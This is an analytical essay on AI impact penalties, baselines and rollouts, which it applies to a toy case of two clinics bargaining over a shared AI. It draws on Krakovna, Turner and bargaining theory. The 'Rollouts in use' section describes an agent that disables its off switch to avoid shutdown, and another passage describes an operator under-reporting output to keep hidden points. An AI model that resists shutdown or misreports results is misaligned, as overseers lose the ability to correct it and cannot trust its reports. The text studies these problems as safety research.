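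Something similar can happen without anyone planning it. Fremantle Shipping News (2026) quotes figures from an official review of the Australian reform. The national government expected the changes to cost about 5 billion Australian dollars by 2024–25, but they cost almost 23 billion, largely in payments under the guarantee. Western Australia received most of the benefit. The guarantee left the other states no worse off, but they missed out on the gains of about 1.1 billion between them that they had been told to expect. The Productivity Commission's *GST distribution reforms* ties the cost to the price of iron ore and puts the guarantee payments at about 6 billion a year, with 12 billion possible if prices or production rise. The guarantee also relied on a national government that could pay from outside the shared pool, and Ash and Birch have no such government.

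The clinics need a rule that assigns every point above the floors, including those the operator keeps. They could treat the operator as a third party to the bargain, with a fallback of 0. The surplus is then 30 − 6 − 12 − 0 = 12, and the Nash solution gives each of the three parties a third of it. Ash gets 10, Birch 16 and the operator 4.

The rule works only if the clinics can check the total. If the operator reported 21 points instead of 30, the apparent surplus would be 3. The operator would then pay Ash 7 and Birch 13 and keep 10, including the 9 it had hidden. So the clinics should insist on an audit of both what the AI produces and what they receive.

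### Floors on running totals

Offsetting can also return if the guarantee covers a total over several years. Without the AI, Birch would get 10, 10, 11 and 12 points in years 0 to 3, for a total of 43. Suppose that with the AI it gets 14, 14 and 13 in the first three years, or 41 in all. A guarantee on the four-year total then requires only 2 points in year 3, when Birch would have had 12 without the AI. If Birch gets only those 2 points, its earlier gains offset the year 3 loss and its total is 43, the same as without the AI.

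Researchers have studied such floors in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it doesn't know. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try out new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. They require that, after every round *t*,

total reward so far ≥ (1 − *α*) · (total the default action would have earned so far)

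with *α* at 0.1 for this company. The difference between the two sides is the learner's budget. When the budget is large enough, the learner can risk an unfamiliar action, and when it runs low the learner goes back to the default. With *α* at 0, Birch has a budget of 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 after three years, which is why its payment can drop from 12 to 2.

A running total does no harm if the principal can save. If Birch had saved its 10 extra points, it could add them to the 2 and have its 12. But a clinic that thinks its gains are its own will spend them, perhaps on a new wing, and it can't save good care from year 1 for a patient who falls ill in year 3. Birch's freedom to leave wouldn't help much either, because its exit value in year 3 is 3, and an operator that wanted to keep it would only have to give it slightly more than that.

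A guarantee checked only on the total at the end of the period is weaker still. The Australian guarantee is like this because it covers the cumulative amount over the transition. A guarantee like this would let the AI give Birch nothing for three years and 43 points in the fourth, by which time Birch might have closed. Wu and colleagues' rule at least keeps Birch from falling behind at any time. They also prove that, in their main setting, checking only at the end would not improve the best possible guarantee on a learner's losses from not knowing which action is best.

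The alternative is a separate floor for each period. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, require the learner's expected reward in every round to be at least 1 − *α* times that of the default. Their example is a clinical trial, where good results for earlier patients don't help the one who gets a bad treatment. The requirement concerns expected reward, so a patient can still be unlucky, but the experimenter can't knowingly give one patient a much worse treatment to learn something that helps the rest. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same kind of floor.

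Moradipari and colleagues found that, over a long run, the learner's total loss from not knowing the best action grows at about the same rate under the stricter floor as it would with no floor at all. This result requires *α* to be above zero. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025), the learner starts by mixing a little random exploration into the default action. The amount it may mix in is proportional to *α*, so at zero it would never try anything new. The clinics could allow a slack of 5%, which would put Birch's minimum in year 3 at 11.4, or have the operator cover any losses from the AI's experiments.

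Afsharrad and colleagues also show how a floor can fail even when it applies in every round. Their system serves several agents, and the formal requirement applies to the agents' average reward. In year 3, it would require the clinics to average 9, which the AI could achieve by giving Ash 18 and Birch nothing. One clinic's gain would then offset the other's loss, just as a running total lets one year's gain offset another year's loss.

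Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call the version that runs over time "error cancellation", and say that it makes learning unsafe. They study agents that must respect safety limits while they learn. The usual analyses let an agent make up for breaking a limit in one round by staying well inside it in another, and Müller and colleagues prove that an agent can learn without that allowance. For the clinics, the matching rule is to add up shortfalls and never subtract gains. If *x*ᵢₜ is what clinic *i* receives in year *t* and *d*ᵢₜ is its no-AI value, the guarantee holds when

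the sum over all *i* and *t* of max(0, *d*ᵢₜ − *x*ᵢₜ) = 0.

With a payment of 2 in year 3, Birch's shortfall is 10, whatever it received earlier.

Running totals can still be a fair way to divide what lies above the floors. Suppose that while Birch received 14, 14 and 13, Ash got only its no-AI values of 10, 9 and 7. Ash could reasonably ask for a larger share now. If the clinics apply the Nash solution to their gains over all four years, an ordinary year 3 gives Ash 17 and Birch 13, and each ends up 11 points ahead over the whole period. Both amounts are above that year's floors. In a bad year 3, with only 19 points to divide, the same calculation would give Ash 11.5 and Birch 7.5, which is below Birch's floor of 12. The clinics therefore need a separate rule that puts the yearly floors first, giving Birch 12 and Ash the remaining 7.

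## An open door: delayed harm under a stepwise baseline

The stepwise inaction baseline handled the vase on the belt well because the rescued vase became part of the comparison world. But everything else the agent has set in motion also becomes part of that world, including harm the agent could still prevent.

### The trip to the store

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to go from a house to a store. There is a vase in the house. The agent must open the front door to get out, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks the vase over. It can make the trip in two ways:

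- open the door, leave it open while the vase breaks, and go to the store
- open the door, close it again, and go to the store with the vase still intact

The designer wants the second. Suppose a broken vase counts as a deviation of 1, nothing else counts, and the penalty ignores gains. The agent then pays the following:

| | Stepwise baseline | Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Inaction baseline |
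|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the door | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves it open, and the vase breaks | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Goes to the store | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total if it leaves the door open | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total if it closes the door | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The plain stepwise baseline misses the harm because the agent's latest action never changes whether the vase is intact at that step. When the agent opens the door, the vase is intact, as it would have been if the agent had stayed inside. The vase breaks a step later, but it would also have broken if the agent had stood still during that step, because the door was already open.

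Inaction rollouts do capture the harm. If the agent opens the door and then does nothing, the vase is forecast to break. If it stays in the house and does nothing, the vase survives. The agent therefore receives a penalty of 1 for opening the door, even if it is about to close the door, because the forecast is calculated as if the agent will do nothing more. Once it is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, and closing the door doesn't cancel the earlier penalty. A penalty that counts change in both directions is worse still, because an intact vase now differs from the default and the agent is penalized for saving it.

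Lindner and colleagues criticise rollouts for a related reason. They point out that an agent cannot plan the landing of a jump if the forecast allows it no further actions after takeoff. They propose basing the forecasts on what the agent intends to do. An agent that planned to close the door would then incur no penalty for opening it. But once outside, it would also lose nothing by dropping the plan, so this change helps only if something makes the agent keep to its plan.

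### Rollouts in use

A single penalty can still be much better than none. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that someone will shut down after two steps unless it disables its off switch. Suppose the penalty depends only on how long the agent could stay switched on. With the discount factor of 0.996 from their experiments, disabling the switch now is worth 250, and waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. A one-step comparison therefore gives a penalty of 1. A rollout in which the agent keeps waiting ends in shutdown, which raises the penalty to 250. In their gridworld tests, the agent that learned without rollouts disabled the switch.

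Designers also have to choose how far ahead to look. Turner and colleagues compared the two forecasts at a single point, the ninth time step, so their penalty would miss anything that happened later. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the forecasts at every future step and give the state *k* steps ahead a weight of

(1 − *γ*) · *γ*^*k*.

If the agent puts a vase on a belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the penalty with *γ* = 0.99 is about 98% of the penalty for breaking it immediately.

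Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the stepwise comparison in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They penalise a language-model agent based on the difference between the scores a group of overseers give its action and a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing, in the same state.

### Offsetting that the designer wants

Writing as Vika, Krakovna gives a second example. A car has to accelerate to get from A to B, and after that it keeps its speed by default. On the way there is a red light, and a pedestrian is crossing. With rollouts, the agent pays for the pedestrian's death when it accelerates. From then on, hitting the pedestrian is the default, and the agent would probably have to pay for braking. With an inaction baseline, the car would still be standing at A with the pedestrian unharmed, so the agent has a reason to brake. (A moving car also raises the question of whether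 doing nothing is a sensible baseline at all.)

Stuart Armstrong replied that the example shows a need for penalties that account for what things mean to people, since a dead pedestrian is bad and a pigeon startled into flight is fine. Krakovna disagreed. She thought the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect it has set up, and the deviation measure should treat the pedestrian's death as a larger effect than the pigeon's flight.

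Braking and closing the door are both cases of offsetting, which the stepwise baseline was supposed to prevent. The 2020 paper distinguishes wanted from unwanted offsetting by whether the effect being offset is part of the task. The agent took the vase off the belt to keep it whole, so it shouldn't put the vase back. It opened the door only to get to the store, so it should close the door. A stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to put the vase back or close the door, while an inaction baseline gives it a reason to do both.

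Krakovna has proposed two remedies, and both start from the inaction baseline. The first rewards the agent for every state in which the task is complete. In the vase gridworld, the agent would get a point for each step with the vase intact, instead of a single reward for lifting it off the belt. As long as that point outweighs the penalty for the step, the agent leaves the vase alone. In the door example, the penalty already gives the agent a reason to close the door.

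Lindner and colleagues' three objections to this remedy also apply to the company that operates the clinics' AI. Suppose the clinics pay the operator for every year in which Birch does well. The operator might then keep up Birch's results in ways that harm its patients. Booking appointments is never finished, so there is no completed state to pay for. The operator also has a reason to make leaving hard, because it loses its income if Birch leaves.

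The second remedy restarts the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. Krakovna specifies that the restarted baseline then changes as the world would have if the agent had done nothing more. If it stayed fixed, it would be a starting-state baseline, with the problems that baseline caused in the sushi gridworld. After the agent collects its 50 points for the vase, the comparison world contains a vase that is off the belt, so putting it back would count as a deviation. In the door example, the agent earns no reward before it reaches the store, so until then the comparison world is still the house with its door shut.

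This only works if rewards are rare and mark real success. Suppose the designer added a small reward for leaving the house, to speed up learning. The baseline would restart at that point, with the door open and the wind blowing, and the agent would again have no reason to close the door. Krakovna would therefore use this remedy only when there are no such rewards for partial progress, and would add rollouts at each restart to detect harm already set in motion.

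Lindner and colleagues suggest instead that a designer could use a causal graph of the environment to identify everything that follows from reaching the goal, then forbid the agent from undoing those effects and let it undo the rest. They don't know how to extend this to tasks without a distinct goal.

### Birch's open door

Laying off its booking clerks was much like opening the door. It did Birch no harm at the time, because the AI was handling the bookings. But the gap between what Birch would have had without the AI and what it could get by leaving grew from 0 in year 0 to 2, then 6, then 9.

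Suppose the clinics charge the operator for this gap, as a designer charges an agent for its impact. A stepwise charge covers only what the latest year has added. A charge against the no-AI value covers the whole gap every year. If nothing changes in year 4, they come to:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise charge | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Charge against the no-AI value | 2 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

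The stepwise charge assumes that each year's loss comes from that year's reliance on the AI. If the whole loss instead became inevitable when the clerks left, a charge with rollouts would apply all 9 points at that moment. Either way, the charge then stops while Birch still depends on the AI.

Now suppose the operator could give up 5 points to train new clerks, which would permanently reduce the gap from 9 to 3. Under the stepwise charge, the training would save the operator nothing, just as closing the door saves the agent nothing. Under the other charge, it would save 6 points a year, so the operator would recover the 5 points within the first year.

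A no-AI floor creates the same incentive only if it also protects Birch when the AI is unavailable or Birch has left. While Birch stays, the AI can give it 12 of the 30 points they produce together, so the operator has no reason to care how Birch would manage alone. If the operator also guarantees Birch 12 points in a year without the AI, it has to add 9 to the 3 that Birch can produce alone, or only 3 if it has trained the clerks. The strength of the incentive to train them depends on how likely such a year is. If Birch is certain to leave, the operator recovers the points it put into training in a year. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the AI will be out of service, training saves 0.6 points a year on average, and the operator needs more than eight years to recover what it put in.

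Birch, however, helped create this risk. If the other parties will always make up its shortfall, Birch can save the clerks' wages and leave those parties with the risk. So the guarantee should probably require Birch to keep a minimum number of staff, or exclude losses from cuts that the other parties had advised against.

Dependence may not always grow in this way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one direct study of whether doctors lose skills after using AI. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors in Poland before and after their centres introduced software that points out suspicious growths. When the doctors worked without the software, the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study covered only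 the three months before and the three months after, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after the use of similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using the software and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors did better with the software, and after it was removed they did no worse than at the start. But all these doctors kept doing the procedures themselves, whereas Birch no longer has anyone who does its bookings.

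An AI's memory can also make leaving harder. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) describes how people come to rely on an AI's record of their commitments and preferences. If they can't take that record, they lose it when they change providers. Birch could protect part of its exit value by insisting from the start on regular copies of its records that other systems can read.

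### A guarantee that holds while Birch loses

If the clinics use exit values as fallbacks, the guarantee weakens as Birch becomes more dependent. In year 3, a bad year, the clinics have 19 points to share, and their fallbacks are 5 for Ash and 3 for Birch. The Nash solution splits the surplus of 11 equally, giving Ash 10.5 and Birch 8.5. Each clinic gets 5.5 points more than it would by leaving, so the guarantee is met. Yet Birch has less than the 10 it started with and the 12 it would have had without the AI. The shortage doesn't explain Birch's loss, because 19 points were enough to cover both clinics' no-AI values.

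Birch loses just as much in good years, but the loss is harder to see. Using exit values instead of no-AI fallbacks reduces what Birch gets by half the difference between its own gap and Ash's, however much there is to share. Ash's gap is 0, 1 and 1 in the three years, so Birch loses 1 point in year 1, 2.5 in year 2 and 4 in year 3. In an ordinary year 3, Birch still gets 14, which is more than its no-AI value of 12, but it would have got 18 with no-AI fallbacks. The missing 4 points go to Ash, so Ash has a reason to support any new feature that makes Birch more dependent.

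In Mohseni's model of humans and AI, as the AI's bargaining power increases, an AI that doesn't care about people gives them only enough to keep them doing the work it needs, or what they would get if bargaining failed, whichever is more. Birch does better as long as the clinics stick to the Nash solution, which gives each half the surplus. If Ash or the operator could dictate the split, a floor at the exit value would protect only 3 points.

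### Restarting at settlements

No-AI values avoid this problem, but they become harder to estimate every year. The clinics might therefore want to copy Krakovna's second remedy and restart the fallbacks from time to time. The obvious time to do this is at a settlement, when both clinics review how things stand and agree to measure from there. Their acceptance would mark the present state as a success, as the reward does for the designer's agent.

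After a restart, each fallback is what the clinic would have had if it had left on the day of the settlement. (Using the payoffs in the last agreement as the new fallbacks would be a different rule.) Assume that a clinic that left would then have gained or lost as many points each year as its no-AI value did. In an ordinary year 3 the date of the last settlement has the following effect:

| Last settlement | Fallbacks in year 3 (Ash, Birch) | Split (Ash, Birch) |
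|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 6, 12 | 12, 18 |
| Year 1 | 6, 10 | 13, 17 |
| Year 2 | 5, 6 | 14.5, 15.5 |
| Year 3 | 5, 3 | 16, 14 |

A settlement in year 1 writes off the 2 points of dependence that Birch had built up by then, but Birch keeps its claim to the 7 that came later. If the clinics settle every year, they write off everything, and the fallbacks are just exit values. Frequent settlements therefore do the same damage as a reward for stepping out of the house. An annual renewal form that a manager signs without much thought shouldn't count as a settlement. Adding rollouts at a restart would correspond to showing both clinics, before they sign, a forecast of how much harder leaving will become because of changes they have already made.

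The two cases differ in who gives the approval. Birch has been weakened by the other party's actions and may accept a settlement only because its alternative is so poor, while a designer who rewards an agent has usually not been weakened by what the agent did.

### Consent from a dependent principal

In *Of the Original Contract*, David Hume argues against the claim that people consent to a government by not leaving the country. He says a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to go. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he left, and who therefore doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying. Birch chose to enter its original agreement, so the comparison doesn't show that the agreement was invalid. But it does cast doubt on what Birch signs later, when leaving would reduce it to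 3 points.

The law might not help Birch much. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021) describes the case of Times Travel, a British travel agent that sold almost nothing but plane tickets to and from Pakistan. A single airline operated those flights and could end its contract with the agent at a month's notice. After a dispute over commission, the agent tried to set aside a contract, arguing that it had agreed only because the airline threatened to do something lawful. It lost in the UK Supreme Court. According to the law firm Travers Smith's *Lawful Act Economic Duress*, the court accepted that such threats can sometimes invalidate a contract, but cited only two sets of circumstances in which they may.

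The clinics could instead write a better rule into their own agreement, one that keeps the old no-AI fallbacks in force if either clinic refuses to settle. Suppose in year 3 Ash proposes to restart both fallbacks at the current exit values. If the arrangement ends when Birch refuses, Birch gets 3 by refusing, so it will accept 14 or anything else above 3. If the old fallbacks stay in force, Birch gets 18 by refusing and will want at least 4 points a year in compensation. Its consent then shows that the settlement is at least as good for it as what the AI owed it, not just better than being stranded.

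Under this rule the clinics would settle less often, because 4 points is also all that Ash gains from the restart. They would need a further benefit to share. For example, if arguing over Birch's no-AI value takes a point a year from each clinic, Ash ends up with 11 and Birch with 17 without a settlement. A settlement that ends the argument and gives Birch 4 points a year leaves them with 12 and 18. Training new clerks might be another benefit, since it would make Birch less dependent instead of only compensating it for its dependence.

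Birch can't count on getting this rule later. Mohseni argues that people should build devices that bind an AI to future terms while they can still halt its development, because the terms of any later device will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. The same applies between the clinics. In year 0 each could walk away with 10 points, so neither had to accept a rule that let the other profit from its dependence. By year 3 Birch would have 3 points if it walked away, 9 fewer than it would have had without the AI. Ash would have 5, only 1 fewer than without the AI.

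## A moving car: when doing nothing is dangerous

The exit values of 5 and 3 apply only if a clinic has time to hire staff and copy its records before it leaves. If the AI stopped without warning, both clinics would do worse than that, and Birch much worse. Impact measures have the same problem because they compare the agent with one that does nothing, and in some jobs doing nothing is the most harmful choice.

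### A crash in the comparison world

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments for reinforcement learning, called the inaction baseline problematic when doing nothing leads to a bad outcome. In a 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where the car will crash if nobody steers it. A stepwise baseline compares the outcome of the agent's action with that crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it receives no penalty, because the crash would have spilt the coffee too.

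Suppose a wrecked car counts as a deviation of 9 and spilt coffee as 1, so that a crash counts as 10. At a bend where the car crashes unless the agent steers, the stepwise penalties are:

| | Losses only | Change in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| Steers, coffee intact | 0 | 10 |
| Steers, coffee spilt | 0 | 9 |
| Does nothing and crashes | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the bottom row are deliberate. Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline partly to ensure that an agent is never penalized for doing nothing, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* adopts it for the same reason. At a bend, doing nothing crashes the car, so the agent receives no penalty for the crash. The two-sided penalty is even worse because it penalizes the agent by 10 for staying on the road and lowers that penalty by 1 if the agent spills the coffee.

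With rollouts, the problem occurs on the straights as well as the bends. Suppose the next bend is five steps away. A one-step comparison gives the full penalty of 1 for spilling the coffee, because the car would still have been on the road if the agent had done nothing. But a rollout predicts a crash in five steps, so the agent has only lost the coffee five steps early. With Krakovna and colleagues' weights and *γ* = 0.99, the penalty falls to about 0.05.

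The definition also implies that rollouts can penalize an agent repeatedly for driving well. On a long, straight motorway, a car stays in its lane if nobody touches the wheel. To change lanes, the agent turns the wheel slightly and then straightens it. In the forecast made after the first movement, the wheel stays turned and the car hits the barrier, say two steps later. The agent receives a penalty of about 9.8 for a crash that never happens, and straightening the wheel doesn't cancel it. Over thirty lane changes, the penalties add up to about 294.

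For a trip that earns a reward of 50, the agent will go only if *β* is below about 0.17. The penalty for spilling coffee is then less than 0.17 points of reward. Lindner and colleagues describe this dilemma for environments where ordinary actions, such as moving, have large consequences.

Naiff and Goel extend the driving example to any task that requires a series of actions and in which a sudden interruption does harm. They also consider letting the agent choose a policy for several steps at once and comparing the result with the same number of steps of inaction. A completed lane change would then receive only a very small penalty. But on a winding road, the car in the inaction comparison would crash because nobody is steering it, so the agent would still not be penalized for spilling coffee.

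An inaction baseline avoids the crash if the agent starts with a parked car, because the comparison car never moves. Lindner and colleagues point out that this fails when an AI takes over a moving car from a human. The result then depends on how doing nothing is defined. If the AI is in control and never acts, the comparison car crashes soon after the handover, and a two-sided penalty would give an agent that has arrived safely a reason to wreck the car. If nobody ever switched the AI on, which is the definition Armstrong and Levinstein used, the human keeps driving.

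No-AI values escape the problem in the same way. Without the AI, Birch's booking clerks would still be at their desks.

### Following the road

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default than inaction, such as following the road. The comparison car then rounds the bend without spilling the coffee. The agent's penalty is 1 for a spill, 10 for a crash and 0 for steering.

They add that such a policy is hard to define without knowing the task. "Follow the road" leaves open which way to go at a fork, and it is useless for a tractor in a field or for a chemical plant. Stopping is a reasonable default on a quiet lane but a dangerous one on a level crossing. The choice of default also determines which harms the agent is penalized for. If the car would run over a hedgehog under the default, the agent can run it over without penalty.

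Lindner and colleagues consider having experts write a safe policy for each task, but say this can take a long time and is not always feasible. They think researchers must solve the problem before using impact penalties for continuous control, which includes driving. In the comments on Vika's post, Alexander Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens and comparing the agent with it at each step, but somebody would still have to decide what to train that policy to do.

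In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argue that the default doesn't have to be safe, since its only purpose is to filter out what the agent did not cause. This is convincing when the agent is a bystander, as in the sushi example, but much less so when the agent is driving, because a driver who lets go of the wheel does cause the crash. They leave the choice of default to future work. Krakovna told AXRP in 2021 that there might be no elegant answer, and that designers might have to settle for something "not too bad in practice".

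### When the clinics' AI stops

"No agreement" also needs a default policy, because somebody has to specify what the AI does if the clinics fail to agree. It could hand over its work and then stop, which gives the exit values. Or it could halt at once. Ash would manage fairly well, with 4 points instead of 5. Birch would have patients arriving for appointments that nobody could look up, and would still have to pay for its building and staff. Suppose that leaves it with −6. In an ordinary year 3, with 30 points to share, the Nash solution gives:

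| If the clinics fail to agree | Fallbacks (Ash, Birch) | Surplus | Split (Ash, Birch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly exit | 5, 3 | 22 | 16, 14 |
| Abrupt halt | 4, −6 | 32 | 20, 10 |

Birch loses 4 points a year because of a halt that nobody expects, even though the clinics reach an agreement and the AI never stops. Birch would lose 9 more points from a halt than from an orderly exit, while Ash would lose only 1 more. Half of that 8-point difference moves from Birch to Ash.

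The halt is almost useless as a floor, because an AI could leave Birch with −5 and still satisfy the guarantee. Similarly, an agent can spill coffee without penalty when the alternative is a crash.

The clinics have an advantage over the designer of a general impact measure, though, because they know what their AI is for. They could agree that if talks fail, it will honour existing appointments for three months, hand over its records and take on nothing new. This default corresponds to the car following the road. An AI with a narrow job therefore mostly avoids the difficulty of defining a default without knowing the task. The difficulty would return for a general assistant that does hundreds of jobs for its principals, because each job needs its own handover.

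Ash would also gain 4 points a year by keeping the handover rules vague, even if it never threatens to cause a halt on purpose. The clinics should write those rules in year 0, when neither depends on the AI.

### Delay and breakdown

It seems odd that an event nobody expects should move 4 points. Whether it would depends on why the clinics settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two models in which the parties take turns making offers. In one, they settle because they dislike delay, and in the other because the talks might break down. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, the result in each model approaches a Nash solution, provided the disagreement point is the right one for that model. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains where that point lies.

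Take delay first. Suppose both clinics get 0 for as long as they are in dispute, and a point received one round later is worth *δ* points now. Ash proposes to keep *x* of the 30 points. If Birch refuses, it makes the next proposal and can keep *x* itself, so it accepts only if

30 − *x* ≥ *δ* · *x*.

Ash therefore asks for *x* = 30 / (1 + *δ*). With *δ* at 0.99, Ash gets 15.08 and Birch gets 14.92. As the rounds get shorter, the small advantage of going first shrinks toward zero and the split approaches (15, 15). That split is the Nash solution with a disagreement point of (0, 0), which is what the clinics get during the dispute.

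Now suppose either clinic can leave after refusing an offer, and that Ash would then get 5 and Birch would get 3. Economists call these outside options. Ash might threaten to leave unless it gets 16, but Birch can ignore the threat, because Ash would be giving up 15 points to get 5. The split stays at (15, 15). An outside option matters only if it is worth more than the share its owner would get anyway. If it is, the owner gets the value of the option and the other side gets the rest.

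The next table keeps Ash's exit value at 5 and varies Birch's.

| Birch's exit value | Split with exit values as the disagreement point | Split with exit values as outside options |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16, 14 | 15, 15 |
| 12 | 11.5, 18.5 | 15, 15 |
| 17 | 9, 21 | 13, 17 |

Binmore and colleagues say that economists who model wage negotiations often ignore timing and use exit values (the middle column) as the disagreement point.

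In the breakdown model, delay itself doesn't reduce the payoffs, but after each refusal there is a small chance that an outside event ends the talks. The disagreement point is whatever the parties get after that event. If the event is a regulator shutting down the AI without notice, the disagreement point is (4, −6) and the split is (20, 10). Birch's right to an orderly exit doesn't change the split, because the exit is worth 3 to Birch, who already gets 10.

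Usually both pressures are present. Let *λ* be the rate at which breakdowns occur, *ρ* the rate at which both clinics discount the future, and *b*ᵢ what clinic *i* gets after a breakdown. Its entry in the disagreement point is then

*λ* · *b*ᵢ / (*λ* + *ρ*).

Binmore and colleagues assume that a breakdown is better than an endless dispute. That is false for Birch here, but the same derivation works. If the two rates are equal, the disagreement point is (2, −3) and the split is (17.5, 12.5). If *λ* is a tenth of *ρ*, the split is about (15.5, 14.5). So a remote risk of a halt has a large effect only when the clinics have little other reason to hurry.

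By contrast, what the AI does during a dispute can greatly change the split. In Binmore and colleagues' example of a strike, the relevant payoffs are what each side receives while the strike lasts. If the AI stops work until the clinics settle, they get 4 and −6 in the meantime, and the split is again (20, 10). If it instead delivers only their no-AI values of 6 and 12, the split is (12, 18). The clinics could therefore use no-AI fallbacks in their bargaining by setting a rule for what the AI does during disputes, without having to persuade each other that those fallbacks are fair.

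### A floor or a starting point

The clinics can use an exit value as a floor or as the starting point for dividing the surplus, and promising the first use doesn't commit them to the second. As floors, the exit values guarantee Ash 5 points and Birch 3, which they could get anyway by leaving. In an ordinary year 3, neither floor affects a split of (15, 15). Using the same values as the starting point moves one point from Birch to Ash.

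The choice also changes the clinics' incentives. If exit values are only floors, Birch can't increase its share by rehiring clerks it doesn't need unless that raises its exit value above 15. Gradually losing exit value, as in the open-door case, doesn't reduce its share either, as long as its growing dependence doesn't also make disputes harder for it to bear.

Unfortunately, a clinic that can't do its own bookings probably does worse in the delay model too, because the more patient side gets more and such a clinic is likely to be in a hurry. If Birch discounts the future at twice Ash's rate, it gets a third of the 30 points, or 10, the same as under the threat of an abrupt halt.

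The result about outside options also depends on when a party can leave. In the version above, a clinic can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep it. Binmore and colleagues report that Avner Shaked instead let a party leave when the other side refuses its offer, as if hanging up the telephone. The model then has several possible outcomes, and in some of them a party can successfully threaten that its offer is final. Binmore and colleagues also find it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached very different conclusions about outside options using a somewhat different model.

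The prediction of a single split also fails with three parties. In another of Shaked's examples, three players take turns proposing a division. If a payoff in the next round is worth at least half as much as the same payoff now, any division can be an equilibrium. The clinics would have this problem if the company that operates the AI joined the bargaining.

Binmore and colleagues say that their theory has only "peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement would be. It predicts that two rational and equally patient clinics would accept a split of (15, 15) if they got nothing during a dispute. Birch would get 3 points more if the clinics divided the surplus over their no-AI values, but the model isn't meant to determine whether Ash owes Birch those points.

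## Tea and coffee: keeping an AI able to serve each principal

Two principals can bargain only over what the AI can still do. If it has permanently given up one principal's work in favour of the other's, no later agreement can bring that work back. In 2021 Alexander Turner proposed a way to stop an AI from doing this, starting from attainable utility preservation, the impact penalty that he and others had designed for an agent with one principal.

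### The penalty

The attainable utility of a goal is the most reward an agent could collect from now on if it pursued only that goal. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the attainable utility of goal *i* if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. With *n* goals, the agent receives

*R*(*s*, *a*) − (*λ*/*n*) · Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

where *R* is the task reward and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is the average change in the agent's abilities, compared with doing nothing at that step, so the baseline is stepwise.

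Designers measure an AI's abilities because they make mistakes and want to correct them later. Turner and colleagues describe a factory robot with a badly chosen reward. If the robot spills paint, every future task that needs a clean floor becomes harder, probably including the one the designers should have given it. The designers don't know which task that is, so they protect the robot's ability to do many others. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 randomly generated goals in their gridworlds, but five were enough. Of the seven agents they tested, only the one with a stepwise baseline, rollouts and a penalty for both increases and decreases in ability passed all five tests.

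Thirty random goals are too many to learn in a large environment. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, therefore used a single goal in SafeLife, the test environment based on Conway's Game of Life. They let an agent explore, trained a small network to compress each view of the board into one number, and made that number the goal. Although the number has no particular meaning to a person, the method worked well on a task where new cells kept appearing at random. Compared with an agent with no penalty, the penalized agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects. On another task, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects. Turner and colleagues suspect that one goal can be enough because destroying a pattern makes most goals harder at once.

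They also tested an agent that was penalized for every cell that differed from the starting board. On two of the three tasks without random cells, it caused fewer side effects than the agent with the attainable utility penalty, though it earned less reward. Where random cells kept appearing, it wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. This result fits the objection that a starting-state baseline penalizes an agent for changes it did not cause, although the two penalties differ in what they measure as well as in their baselines.

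### Two drinkers and a gem

In Turner's example with several principals, one wants only coffee and one wants only tea. The AI starts out making one cup of each per turn. It can switch permanently to making two cups of coffee or two cups of tea per turn.

If the principals hold the same beliefs and discount the future equally, a theorem by John Harsanyi implies that any Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their goals. Let *θ* be the weight on coffee and 1 − *θ* the weight on tea. Making both drinks is worth *θ* + (1 − *θ*) = 1 per turn, and making only coffee is worth 2*θ*. The AI therefore switches to making only coffee whenever *θ* is above one half, so even a weight of 0.51 leaves the tea drinker with no more tea.

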